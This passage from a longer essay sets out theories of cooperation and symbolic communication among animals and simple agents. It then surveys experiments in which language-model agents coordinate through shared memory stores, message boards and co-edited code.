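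Ant colonies can therefore rely on anonymous trails, as long as most of the readers are sisters. Insects also check who belongs to the colony. Bees attack bees from other hives, which smell different. The hive's scent identifies only the group, so it doesn't expose a lazy member, but close relatives have less reason to be lazy.

Unrelated agents can acquire a shared interest if their group competes with another. CRCA-CBI, the Toulouse laboratory where Bassanetti worked, summarises 16 series of experiments with the rating game. When two groups competed, their members cooperated to beat the other side. When members also competed with one another, cooperation varied. Gärdenfors cites similar findings from other experiments, along with Hamilton's warning that whatever favours cooperation within groups also favours hostility between them. His example is a chimpanzee community at Gombe in Tanzania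 that split in two, after which animals that had played together and groomed one another were soon killing each other.

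## The argument that richer cooperation needs symbols

The players in the Toulouse game had competing interests, but the good cells they searched for were already on the grid. People also cooperate on things that do not exist yet, such as a well that a village might dig. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors and the philosopher Ingar Brinck, both at Lund University in Sweden, argue that such cooperation requires symbols. If they are right, agents that coordinate only through scent, pebbles or mud cannot cooperate this way.

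### Cued and detached representations

The argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of animal representation. In *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, Gärdenfors (1995) uses "representation" for whatever an animal adds to the information from its senses. A cued representation stands for something in the present situation, or something that a recent event has brought to mind. A cat has a cued representation when it hears crunching in a closet and expects a mouse it can't see. A detached representation needs no such trigger. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves and comes back to fish for termites. He thinks the chimpanzee must have had the stick in mind before it made one. He admits that detachment comes in degrees.

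Some animals manage without either kind of representation. A snake strikes at a mouse by sight or heat, follows the wounded mouse by smell and finds its head by touch. Even if the mouse dies in full view, the snake tracks it by smell. Each sense controls its own step, and Gärdenfors doubts that the snake represents a mouse at all. Strictly reactive agents work the same way. An agent with a few internal states can remember that it has just found food, but this memory is at most a cued representation, because finding the food triggered it.

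Detached representations make planning possible because they let an animal try out actions in its mind first. Gärdenfors follows the cognitive scientist Agneta Gulz in separating immediate planning, for a need the animal has now, from anticipatory planning, for a need it will have later. The chimpanzee at the termite hill is planning for a present appetite. Gärdenfors concludes that a squirrel gathering food for the winter isn't planning, because it goes on gathering until the urge passes even if someone fills its stores. People do plan for later needs, such as when they build shelters in summer because they can imagine being cold.

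### Signals, icons and symbols

Gärdenfors (2002), in *Cooperation and the Evolution of Symbolic Communication*, uses this distinction to separate signals, which refer to something cued, from symbols, which refer to something detached. He quotes the ethologist Sverre Sjölander, who points out that a dog can let its owner know that there is a rat here, but not that there is one in the next room. Two prisoners in a dark cell, by contrast, can talk about life on a sunny island.

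An icon is a sign that resembles what it stands for, such as a mime or a drawing. Gärdenfors and Warglien, in *Cooperation, Conceptual Spaces and the Evolution of Semantics*, argue that the simplest sign that will work depends on what the partners are communicating about:

| What the sign is about | Example | Simplest sign that works |
|---|---|---|
| Something present | A deer in front of both people | Pointing or a call |
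| Something absent that both know of | The deer by the river yesterday | A mime, if they share enough background |
| Something new to the receiver | A new kind of defence wall | Symbols, except in rare cases |

Symbols in this sense are conventional and can be combined. Someone who has never seen a defence wall can understand "a ring of stones, higher than a man, around the whole camp" because each part is familiar.

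### What each kind of cooperation demands

Gärdenfors later ranked forms of cooperation roughly by their cognitive demands. The more demanding forms require a theory of mind, the ability to judge what others believe, want and intend.

| Form of cooperation | Demands on the mind | Demands on communication |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking | Perception | None |
| Favouring one's own group | Recognising its members | None |
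| Direct reciprocity | Recognising individuals, memory, patience, comparing values | None |
| Reputation | The same, plus some empathy | Miming or simple symbols |
| Future goals | Recognising individuals, memory, anticipatory planning, comparing values, a fuller theory of mind | Symbols, but no grammar |
| Commitments and contracts | Recognising individuals, memory, anticipatory planning, joint beliefs | Symbols, but no grammar |
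| Conventions | Common knowledge | None, though symbols help |

Reactive agents can flock and favour their own group. With a bit of memory for each partner, they can also manage a simple form of direct reciprocity.

Reputation extends cooperation to people who may never meet again. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, because the person who repays a favour is not the one who received it. In a 2005 model by Nowak and Sigmund that Gärdenfors describes, any two players meet at most once, so a victim cannot retaliate. Instead, onlookers notice who helps and who refuses, and they spread the news. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. A player who refuses avoids losing 1 but later misses a gain of 3 if the next potential helper has heard of the refusal. Helping therefore gives a higher payoff than refusing if the chance that the next potential helper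 hears of a refusal is above one third.

A player who refuses to help a cheat may look like a cheat too. Nowak and Sigmund found only eight evolutionarily stable strategies (ones that rare alternatives cannot displace), and all eight distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Gärdenfors concludes that the players need a way to refer to absent individuals and to say who was good or bad to whom. He knows of no animal communication system that can do this. A small group in which everyone sees everyone else does not need such a system.

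A trace could serve much of the same purpose, however. Gärdenfors assumes that each player keeps a private account of everyone's reputation, but each agent could instead carry a visible mark, good or bad, which onlookers can change. An onlooker then needs only a four-entry table showing which mark to give an agent for helping or refusing another whose mark is good or bad. If the table gives a bad mark for refusing a good agent but not for refusing a bad one, it distinguishes justified from unjustified refusals without names, gossip or memory. The mark has to stay with its owner, and the onlookers have to be honest, which the competing players in Toulouse mostly were not.

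Gärdenfors puts conventions late in the list because he has human conventions in mind. When two cars meet on a gravel road in Australia, both drivers keep left, and the rule is common knowledge between them. The evolved predators also followed a convention when they drove the prey north, though they had no beliefs about one another. So a convention can exist without common knowledge, even though people hold their conventions that way.

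### The argument in four premises

Brinck and Gärdenfors (2003), in *Co-operation and Communication in Apes and Humans*, distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In competitive cooperation, the group wants something that is already there and has a settled value, such as food or victory over a rival. In future-directed cooperation, the goal is not available now and has not been before. They are comparing apes with humans, but with the definition of a reactive agent added, their argument also applies to agents that coordinate through traces:

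1. Reactive agents respond only to what is present.
2. Some cooperation concerns goals that are absent or new.
3. The partners must represent such a goal jointly before they act.
4. Only symbols, or something close to them, can give them a joint representation.

If all four premises are true, reactive agents cannot cooperate on new goals. There is little reason to doubt that such goals exist. Brinck and Gärdenfors mention as examples desert irrigation and Brasília, the capital Brazil built in the late 1950s to a plan by Lúcio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer. Each of the other three premises faces objections.

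Brinck and Gärdenfors also claim that sharing a new goal can remove a prisoner's dilemma. In a dry region, each family would rather drink from a neighbour's well than dig its own. They argue that if someone proposes a deeper communal well that yields more water than all the private wells together, cooperating becomes the best choice for everyone.

This does not follow. Suppose ten families need a communal well that takes 30 days of work. If all ten dig, each works three days. If one family stays at home, the other nine work three and a third days each, and the tenth still gets water. The temptation to stay at home disappears only if the well needs all ten families or if the village stops shirkers from drinking. Symbols help the village stop them, because a rule about who may drink next year concerns the future. In his later paper, Gärdenfors says more cautiously that the dilemma may disappear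 or at least become milder.

New alternatives can leave the players worse off, contrary to what Brinck and Gärdenfors write. Two players who can only cooperate get 3 each. If they can also defect, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and may end up with 1 each.

### Trails and dances that point to distant food

An ant at the start of a trail responds to food it cannot sense. A honeybee that returns from a rich patch of flowers dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in the direction the dance indicates. Both cases seem to contradict the claim that simple agents respond only to what is present.

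Gärdenfors answers that the bees' dance is still a signal. He cites Ernst von Glasersfeld's observation that bees have never been seen to communicate about a place they were not coming from or going to. A recent trip triggers the dance, so the representation is cued.

This seems right about bees, but it changes the premise. Reactive agents can respond to distant or past things through a present sign if the two are causally connected, as when an ant finds food and lays scent on the way home. A well that nobody has dug has had no effects, so it has left no trace to follow. The premise holds in a narrower form: if agents only make marks in response to things they have met, no mark can refer to a goal that none of them has met.

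### Termites that finish a mound without a shared goal

Termites finish their mounds although, according to Heylighen, no termite understands the whole structure. When a reader asked about people with conflicting aims, Heylighen replied that agents in general do not need the same goals. If this is right, a group can complete a large project without anyone representing the result.

Brinck and Gärdenfors partly avoid this objection by defining cooperation so that each participant must understand the others' goals. They exclude even a hunt in which chimpanzees chase the same prey without adjusting their movements to one another. By this standard, termites only coordinate, but we cannot infer from the definition what agents like termites can build.

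A better answer, from Gärdenfors, is that ants and bees cannot create new goals of cooperation. Termites inherit the rules they follow to build a mound. If they needed a different structure, their descendants might evolve rules for it, but people in a village can agree on a new kind of wall in an evening. Werfel's climbing robots did build new structures, but a user had to specify each one.

So somebody has to represent a new goal, but not every builder has to. Suppose one villager lays a line of pebbles where a wall should stand. Reactive agents with the single rule "put a stone wherever there is a pebble" will then build a wall of any layout, including a new one. Each pebble has one fixed meaning, and the arrangement carries the plan. Another villager who prefers a different line can move the pebbles, which is a crude form of negotiation. But the villagers cannot use the pebbles to express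 that the wall should be finished before winter, or that it is needed only if the neighbours attack.

Brinck and Gärdenfors could reply that the builders are the planner's tools, because they don't count people who are manipulated towards a goal as cooperating. That is a reasonable use of the word, but their premise then holds only for cooperation between partners who all understand the goal, not for group work in general.

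### Apes that seem to plan

Gärdenfors explains the lack of language in other animals partly by their inability to plan for future needs. Brinck and Gärdenfors support this with an experiment by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson (1995). A chimpanzee pointed at one of two piles of peanuts. The experimenters gave that pile to another chimpanzee, and the first got the other pile. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger pile and were disappointed each time. Children from the age of two have no trouble with the task.

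The experimenters also taught the chimpanzees what quantities the numerals stood for. When the chimpanzees chose between numeral cards instead of piles, they learned to pick the smaller number and so got the larger pile. Brinck and Gärdenfors conclude that symbols can help an animal resist the impulse to respond directly to what is in front of it.

The experiment is weak evidence about planning for future needs because the reward came immediately and the animals already wanted it. They may have understood the rule but been unable to resist the larger pile.

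More direct evidence points the other way. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that apes save tools for later use. Gärdenfors and Warglien denied the same year that this was real counterevidence, but a year later Gärdenfors accepted that some great apes may plan ahead to some extent. This weakens his explanation of why only humans have language more than it weakens the argument about cooperation, because an ape that saves a tool for tomorrow still cannot tell other apes what it has in mind.

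### Showing a new goal by miming

Gärdenfors allows that miming may be enough for reputation, and he and Warglien allow that it might occasionally work for a new goal. Brinck and Gärdenfors expect it to fail for new goals because a mime works by resemblance, so the audience must already know the thing it resembles. Someone can mime how to lift a stone and others will copy the movement, but nobody can mime a defence wall to people who have never seen one.

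Miming also requires the audience to recognise that the gesture is meant to show something. Daniel Povinelli and Daniela O'Neill tested pairs of chimpanzees with a box of food that was too heavy for one animal to pull in. One chimpanzee in each pair already knew the task but did nothing to instruct its inexperienced partner. Brinck and Gärdenfors infer that chimpanzees cannot use icons to help them cooperate.

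But their reason for ruling out icons of new things is too strict. People can recognise something new from a likeness if they know its parts. A villager could put a ring of small stones around a model hut, and anyone familiar with huts and stones might guess what she was proposing. The model combines familiar parts, and Gärdenfors and Warglien treat such combination as a feature of symbols. So sharing a new goal may require signs that combine, whether or not they resemble what they stand for. The stone ring is still ambiguous, since it could represent a goat pen or a village that someone once visited, but a few words would make its meaning clear.

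### A code learned without agreement

Another objection is that agents can acquire conventions without ever discussing them. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis studied how this is possible, using what are now called signalling games. In the simplest one, the world is in state 1 or state 2. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state. Two codes work perfectly: A for 1 and B for 2, or the reverse.

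*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, analyses players that learn only by repeating what worked. The sender has an urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player draws a ball from the urn that matches what it sees, acts on it and puts it back. After a win, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. After a loss, the urns stay the same.

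At the start they win half the time. Suppose in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2. The sender's urn for state 2 now has two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A has two balls marked 2 and one marked 1. The chance of winning in state 2 rises to 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%. In state 1 it falls to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or about 42%, because the receiver is now more likely to draw 2 when it sees A. If they next win in state 1 with B, the chance becomes 5/9 in both states.

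The table shows how the players improve if all their wins fit this code and are divided evenly between the states. The last column gives the information a signal carries about the state. A perfect code for two equally likely states carries one bit.

| Balls in each urn that fit the code, against one that does not | Chance of winning | Information per signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 56% | 0.08 bits |
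| 10 | 83% | 0.56 bits |
| 100 | 98% | 0.92 bits |

Argiento and colleagues prove that the players' success rate approaches 100% with probability 1. Each of the two codes emerges half of the time. The players draw each kind of ball in proportion to its number, like ants with *h* = 1. Those ants never settle on a branch, but the players settle on a code because they add balls only when both draws fit together. The chance of that depends on the product of two shares, so a small lead grows.

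With more states, simple learners can get stuck. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, prove that the learners' success still rises on average, but that they may settle on an imperfect code. For example, with three states and three signals, the sender may use A for states 1 and 2, and B or C for state 3. The players then win two rounds in three. If the sender tries B in state 2, the receiver takes it to mean state 3, so they lose and neither learns from it.

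A signal with no prior meaning can help agents cooperate. Gärdenfors describes an idea that the economist Arthur Robson published in 1990. In a population of defectors, a few mutants give a sign that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who returns it, and defect against the rest. With the usual payoffs, the mutants get 3 from one another and 1 from the defectors, who get 1 from everyone. The advantage lasts until a defector copies the sign.

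### What these learners still lack

The urn players' signals are conventional, since either code would work, but they are not symbols by Gärdenfors's criterion, because the sender always has the state in front of it. Steels, who simulated the rock-collecting robots, later had robots learn shared words through guessing games in which one robot named an object and another tried to pick it out. Gärdenfors and Warglien point out that the object was always present.

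In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study of simulated foragers, trained neural networks developed messages from which the researchers could decode information about distant places and other times. The paper also reports that agents without a message channel could learn to convey information through their actions if they could see each other. Those that could neither see each other nor send messages scored 40%, below chance.

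*It's About Time* (2023) found that agents began to refer to earlier observations only when the researchers changed the design of the agents' networks. Rewarding the agents for predicting temporal relationships was not enough. This fits Gärdenfors's view that displacement (reference to what is not here and now) depends on what an agent can represent. But referring to something an agent has seen is easier than proposing something that nobody has seen.

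The urn players also do not learn what each signal in a combination means on its own. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) illustrates this with a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender indicates dress or suit, and another indicates red or blue. A standard receiver learns to identify all four outfits by learning a separate response to each pair of signals. If it forgets what one sender's signal means, it can no longer use the other's, whereas a person who missed the colour would still know that the outfit was a dress.

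Freeborn fixes this by changing how the receiver learns. One new receiver learns from each signal separately, and another learns from all the available information, including the combinations. Both keep what they know about one signal when they lose what they know about another. So combining signals does not require human intelligence, but the receiver has to learn about the individual signals.

Finally, the players cannot negotiate. Argiento and colleagues note that players who could talk would agree on a code, but talking requires a language. Two players stuck with the three-state code would both gain by changing it together, but neither can suggest this to the other.

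Because of these limits, learned conventions can replace agreement only when a group meets the same situation many times and gets a reward each time it succeeds. The evolved predators had thousands of hunts to find their roles. The urn players reach 98% in the table after an assumed 198 wins. A village that needs a wall before its first attack has no such history of successes to learn from.

### Traces meant to be read

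Unlike ants, some agents leave traces because they expect others to read them. Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2007) point out in *Trace Signals* that such traces need no channel made for messages. A hiker who pushes through nettles leaves a path on the ground without meaning to. If she treads down more nettles than she needs to so that her friends can follow, she is using the path to send them information, which makes it close to a message.

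Tummolini and Castelfranchi say that traces of this kind can carry only a limited range of messages, partly because the trace has to come from an action the agent can perform on the spot. The hiker can show where she went and perhaps that she wants company, but not that the path will flood in spring.

Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi (2009), in *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination*, used a simulation to show how such traces could arise. Their agents lived among safe and poisonous fruits, and neural networks with evolved weights controlled their behaviour. Eating safe fruit made an agent more likely to reproduce, and eating poisonous fruit made it less likely. At first the agents searched individually. Then they began to adjust to the traces that others left as a by-product of their activity. Eventually they also acted in order to inform others about the food, which turned the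 traces into signals.

Evolution favoured this behaviour for its effect on the agents that read the traces, so no agent had to intend it. This is some evidence that reactive agents can come to leave traces for others to read. But the traces referred only to fruit that was already there, in the same way that an ant trail refers to food.

### Fixed marks and written ones

Writing is also a trace, as with edits on Wikipedia. A villager who writes "Let us build a stone wall around the camp before winter, if the neighbours agree" has changed a surface, and others can respond to the change after she has left. Someone can write an objection underneath, and a third person can suggest a fence instead. The readers come to share a representation of a goal that is new and not yet present, without having to meet.

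The argument therefore holds only for marks such as scent, crumbs and pebbles. The agents' rules fix the meaning of each of these marks in advance, and the meaning usually concerns the place where the mark lies. With ten such marks, a group can express ten things about a place. If the marks can follow one another in any order and the readers understand the parts, strings of three give a thousand possibilities, which can refer to other places and times. Symbols can be combined in this way, and they can be traces as well as sounds.

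Symbols also require readers who can use them. A termite that came across a written plan would treat the surface like any other, and a robot with a lookup table would respond only to the strings in its table. Reactive agents can still carry out a new plan if someone lays it out in marks they already respond to, as the pebble line shows. To propose or object to a plan, an agent has to represent something that isn't there and compare it with alternatives. Agents built on language models can write such proposals in a shared file and answer those they find there.

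## Shared workspaces in which traces carry words

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue any text it receives. Engineers turn one into an agent by letting it issue commands, such as opening a file, and adding the results to the text it receives. At each step the model receives its instructions, its task and the record of its earlier steps, and then outputs the next command.

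The model resembles a reactive agent in that it stores nothing itself between steps, and its only record of the job so far is the text in front of it. But it is not strictly a reactive agent, for two reasons. The text can be thousands of words long, while a reactive agent has at most a few internal states. The model has also learned a lot about the world in training, so it can plan and refer to things it can't sense.

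*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) studies the limiting case, in which each call to the model acts as a particle that sees only its neighbours, has no memory or name, and gets the same question as the others. The group can still move from disorder to order. But when the researchers told the model which rule to follow, it always returned the most probable state, and the group could freeze in an arrangement that was only locally good. The group avoided this when the particles chose their own randomness, much as a few straying ants can free a colony from an old trail.

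In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied three agents that kept no text from one turn to the next, but could send one another messages and write in a shared store whose contents decayed. To remember anything, the agents had to write it down and keep restoring it. In repeated runs they took on roles, agreed on protocols and invented myths. Jones and Hauert call the use of the store stigmergy, but because the agents could also send messages, we can't tell how much the store contributed to these results.

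### Channel and content

Because these agents can write, the channel they use and the content they convey become separate questions, which they were not for scent and pebbles. The channel is either a trace left in the surroundings or a message. The content is either a mark whose meaning a rule has fixed or a set of symbols, which can stand for something absent.

| | Trace | Message |
|---|---|---|
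| Fixed mark | An ant's scent, a crumb | The bit with which Balch and Arkin's robots showed that they were busy |
| Symbols | An agent's working notes in a folder that others can open | A request for help on a message board |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as the usual media for traces among language-model agents. One file can contain both traces and messages. A line of code is a work trace, but if its author adds a comment asking the next programmer to test it, that comment is a message.

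All copies of a model share a language from the start, so they don't have to evolve a code as Jim and Giles's predators did. But one agent still has to write something down, and another has to look at it.

### Two halves of one calculation

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents would coordinate through a shared store without being told it was shared. Each run had four agents, all copies of one model, and their instructions mentioned no other agents. Two of them each held half of a calculation. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. The first could work out 34 and the second 39, but neither could reach 1,326 alone because neither had the other's number. The remaining two agents had short problems they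 could solve alone.

The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it could save results instead of recomputing them. An agent had at most 20 steps, and at each one it could list the entry names, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. Entries did not show who had written them.

In that run, which used OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, all four agents listed the store and found it empty. Each then saved its result, and the pair used the names that their tasks gave the two sums. When the pair listed the store again, each agent saw the name of the sum it lacked, read the value and multiplied the two sums. Both submitted 1,326. The other two agents happened to save their results under the same name, so one overwrote the other. The agent that had saved 52 read back 77, noticed that this was wrong and submitted 52.

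Abrahamsson and colleagues gave nine models 50 or 100 runs each. The table leaves out runs that technical faults spoiled.

| Model | Runs | One of the pair wrote to the store | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| gpt-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| gpt-5-nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
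| gpt-5.4-mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking does not follow the models' general ability. OpenAI's smallest model coordinated far more often than Google's more capable one, and Anthropic's smaller model did so more often than its larger one. Most of the difference comes from how the models write entries rather than whether they read them, since agents that saw another agent's entry in a listing went on to read it in 493 of 501 runs.

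### A second look at the store

A follow-up experiment gave each agent a private store and changed nothing else the agents could see. With a shared store, both gpt-6-astra agents in the pair had answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. With private stores, both the original and the rebuilt experiment succeeded in 0 of 50 runs. The agents still saved their results in every run, and they used the store more than before because they repeatedly checked it for a value that never appeared.

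The researchers also removed from the instructions half a sentence that asked agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions, the number of runs in which any gpt-6-astra agent read another agent's entry then fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

The reason is in the step logs. Every agent in the pair listed the store at its first step, when it was still empty, and its partner typically wrote one step later. In the original version, which included the request, 99 of 100 agents looked again after that. Without the request, none of the 100 did. For 71 of them, the partner never wrote. Another 16 had already submitted when the entry appeared, and 13 were still working but did not look again. The request therefore affected writing as well as reading, since agents that did not expect to return to the store also saved less.

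The researchers then placed the partner's result in the store before the run began. All four models tested this way used it, and in the original version both agents answered correctly in at least 48 of 50 runs. The four included claude-sonnet-5 and gemini-3.7-flash, which had hardly ever coordinated. These models can use a trace but seldom leave one.

The difference between shared and private stores is well supported, but the success rates for individual models are less certain. When the second researcher wrote new instructions, gpt-6-astra's pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. One model dropped out of that version because it wrote a sentence before each command and the program rejected its replies. The tasks also gave the agents a shared vocabulary by naming both halves. Each agent was paired with a copy of itself, and agents often coordinate much worse with unfamiliar partners.

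### Signalling, listening and intent

Abrahamsson and colleagues interpret their results with a distinction that Lowe and colleagues drew in 2019 for agents that learn to communicate. Positive signalling means that a message carries information about its sender, such as what it has seen or is about to do, while positive listening means that the message changes what the receiver does. An agent that emits "left" before every left turn shows positive signalling, but there is no positive listening if the other agents behave as they would have without the message.

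Signalling and listening need different tests. To test for signalling, we can compare an agent's messages with its situation. To test for listening, we have to change or remove the messages and see whether the receivers act differently. The private store was a test of listening, so the experiment shows that the entries affected what their readers did.

Agents do not always read the traces that they and others write. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents in a project called the Village that compile long records and rarely return to them. They write guides for newcomers but don't tell newcomers about them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. Giving them a search function did not solve this. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cites an analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues of agents on a social network, in which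 most agents never went back to their own threads and most comments did not engage with what they replied to.

Neither test can show whether an agent wrote in order to be read. The gpt-6-astra agents saved their results just as often in a private store as in a shared one, which Abrahamsson and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were keeping notes for themselves. But the instructions were identical, so the agents could not know which kind of store they had and would have written equally often whatever they intended.

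The logs of the agents' reasoning are slightly more informative. Of 381 agents in the pairs that read another's entry, 21 referred to another party, such as "another worker", and 20 of those did so before they had seen anyone else's entry. None of the 100 gpt-6-astra agents referred to another party. Most of them treated the read as looking up a value that the task had named. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it, so the absence of such a reference is weak evidence.

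To test for intent, an experimenter could tell some agents that others can read the store, then check whether they write more or differently than agents who weren't told, as the hiker trod down extra nettles for her friends. Abrahamsson and colleagues leave this test for later work.

### Agents that choose to post

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, came closer to this test by telling agents about a channel without asking them to use it. Five copies of a model each had to predict the output of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each could try only eight inputs per function. The agents were not told that they all had the same functions. By pooling their results, they could have had up to 40 observations of each function. In half of the comparison, the instructions mentioned a message board but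 no other agents. Posts stayed on the board, and an agent saw them only if it opened the board.

Models from all five providers posted to the board, but only three of the 13 models gained much. On a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.5, Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it. This corresponds to a drop in mean squared error from about 0.59 to 0.06. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. Astra posted more than Argon, about 35 messages per run against 29, but gained much less, so the number of posts doesn't explain the gain. Three Anthropic models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, posted nothing.

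The models that learned from one another posted more when they had more functions in common and least when they could make the most observations of their own. People show a similar pattern in how they rely on others. The pattern also matches Schermerhorn and Scheutz's foragers, which benefited from sharing locations only when there was something worth sharing.

A further test had no board, and the instructions mentioned no folder. The experimenters had left a note in a shared folder, apparently from another agent, that asked for data. Frontier models communicated there too. This shows that they will reply through ordinary files when invited, but not that they would have started the exchange themselves.

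### Writing a program together

In these experiments, each agent could finish its own answer once it had the missing information. When agents write one program together, each agent's code must also work with the code the others write.

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 work in one document without sending each other messages. One agent wrote an outline of the program with a list of gaps to fill. To claim a gap, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds, and checked that its name was still there before going ahead. When two agents claimed a gap at almost the same moment, the document kept one name by a fixed rule. That rule supplies the difference between agents that identical robots at a narrow bridge lack. The names are marker traces and the finished code is a work trace. The agents used both to skip completed parts and match one another's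 style.

Pugachev compared these teams with agents that worked one after another on six small programs, with 50 runs of each kind per program.

| Program | One after another | In parallel | Change in time | Change in length of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Text editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
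| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm display | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

The parallel teams were 13% slower on average. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to the extra code, since the teams took less time per character in five of the six programs. The extra code makes up for the delay only if it improves the programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the programs, and no person checked its grades. It rated the parallel teams' programs 25% higher for performance and 8% lower for code quality. The teams may have written more code because an agent that can't rely on what the others will write adds its own safeguards.

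The document merged every edit without failure, and all the agents ended up with the same text, but that text did not necessarily make sense. Two agents could define the same thing twice, or one could pass on a number where another expected a word. How often this happened is unclear, because Pugachev's figures can't all be right. Pugachev gives a rate of 5% to 10% from an inspection of 60 runs, but also rates of 20% for simple programs and 80% for complex ones.

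A changed definition, unlike a new cell in a wasps' comb, can break code hundreds of lines away. The agents in *CodeCRDT* can read the whole program, but they have to notice which distant line matters.

Written plans can help agents coordinate. *An Accidental Blackboard* (2026), by Giles Edwards-Alexander of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes ten engineers who used many coding agents to build a system for handling airline disruptions in four days. The agents kept their plans in the same repository as the code and updated them as they worked. While one agent wrote a component that searched for solutions, another wrote the component that checked them. The search agent's plan recorded where it would have to call the checker once that existed. When an agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, others left that work alone, and when it was done they found notes on how the result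 worked.

The engineers had told agents to share their changes often only so that errors would surface early, and had not designed any of this. When they later had agents share less often to reduce the load on their overloaded test system, the agents lost the steady flow of updates. The report describes one project without a comparison, but it is a clear case of traces that refer to something nobody has made yet.

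### Larger groups

Pugachev estimates that three to five agents are best even for suitable programs, though he did not test more than five. Larger groups do worse on Silo-Bench, a test that splits information among agents who must combine it. *The Crowd in the Machine* reports more than 1,600 runs in which leading models exchanged plenty of messages but failed to combine them into a correct answer. With 50 or more agents, none succeeded on the hardest tasks.

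Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, trained one model as the rule for every agent in such a group. An agent sees its own data, records from its neighbours and its current commitment, which it may revise. It then chooses an action and may write a record or pass one on. Each record shows how new a claim is, how much support and conflict it has met, and how long until it expires.

Agents send these records to particular neighbours, so the records are messages, but they last and fade like scent. They also avoid the self-renewal that keeps ants circling in a mill. In *Waggle*, an agent can write a new record only if its own data support the claim. An agent that passes on a record can't strengthen it and must shorten its remaining life. A claim with five steps left therefore disappears after being passed on at most five more times, unless an agent with its own evidence writes it again.

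With 64 agents, *Waggle* solved 58.2% of the Silo-Bench tasks. Groups that exchanged messages without keeping them, or that followed fixed rules, solved about 15%, and more rounds of interaction did not close the gap. But Zou and colleagues had also trained their model for this kind of work, so the result does not show how much the lasting records contributed.

Zou and colleagues also prove that, without randomness, such groups can never single out one of two interchangeable members, just as identical robots cannot.

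In a different experiment, Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT put hundreds of identical language-model agents in a simulated world with materials to build from. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) summarises the results. The agents could write programs to control the devices they built. The researchers then removed the agents and exposed the devices to disturbances the agents had not seen. They therefore scored only what remained in the medium, which is also the test for stigmergy.

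Some agents became explorers and others became builders, caretakers or coordinators, although nobody assigned these roles. Unlike Yong and Miikkulainen's identical predators, agents in a large world meet different objects and can respond to them differently.

Agents that shared a world developed a wider and more robust range of devices than a strong comparison group of many isolated searches, of which only the best result counted. Isolated search was still competitive at finding the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes the researchers as calling the result "a bounded form of swarm advantage".

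### Traces against messages on the same task

In SwarmWorld, agents that reused a device had usually come across it themselves rather than heard about it from another agent. This shows which channel the agents used when they had both, but not how well they would have done with only one. A clean comparison of traces and messages would give the same agents the same task and change only the channel. Neither of the other experiments does this, since Eichhorn and colleagues compared a message board with no board, and Abrahamsson and colleagues compared a shared store with a private one.

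People who edit Wikipedia can change an article directly or discuss it on a separate page. Rezgui and Crowston (2018), in *Stigmergic Coordination in Wikipedia*, found that most edits to two articles had no associated discussion, which suggests that editors did much of their coordinating through the text itself. Discussion seemed to go with higher quality, but it may not be the cause, since editors may discuss an article because they already care about it.

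In two demonstrations by Heylighen and four colleagues (2026), about 40 anonymous participants wrote together through traces alone. Heylighen's *Collective Thinking* gives an earlier account, in which about 30 people wrote for an hour. Everyone edited the same online document at once, without a leader or assigned tasks, and could add, move, rewrite or delete anything.

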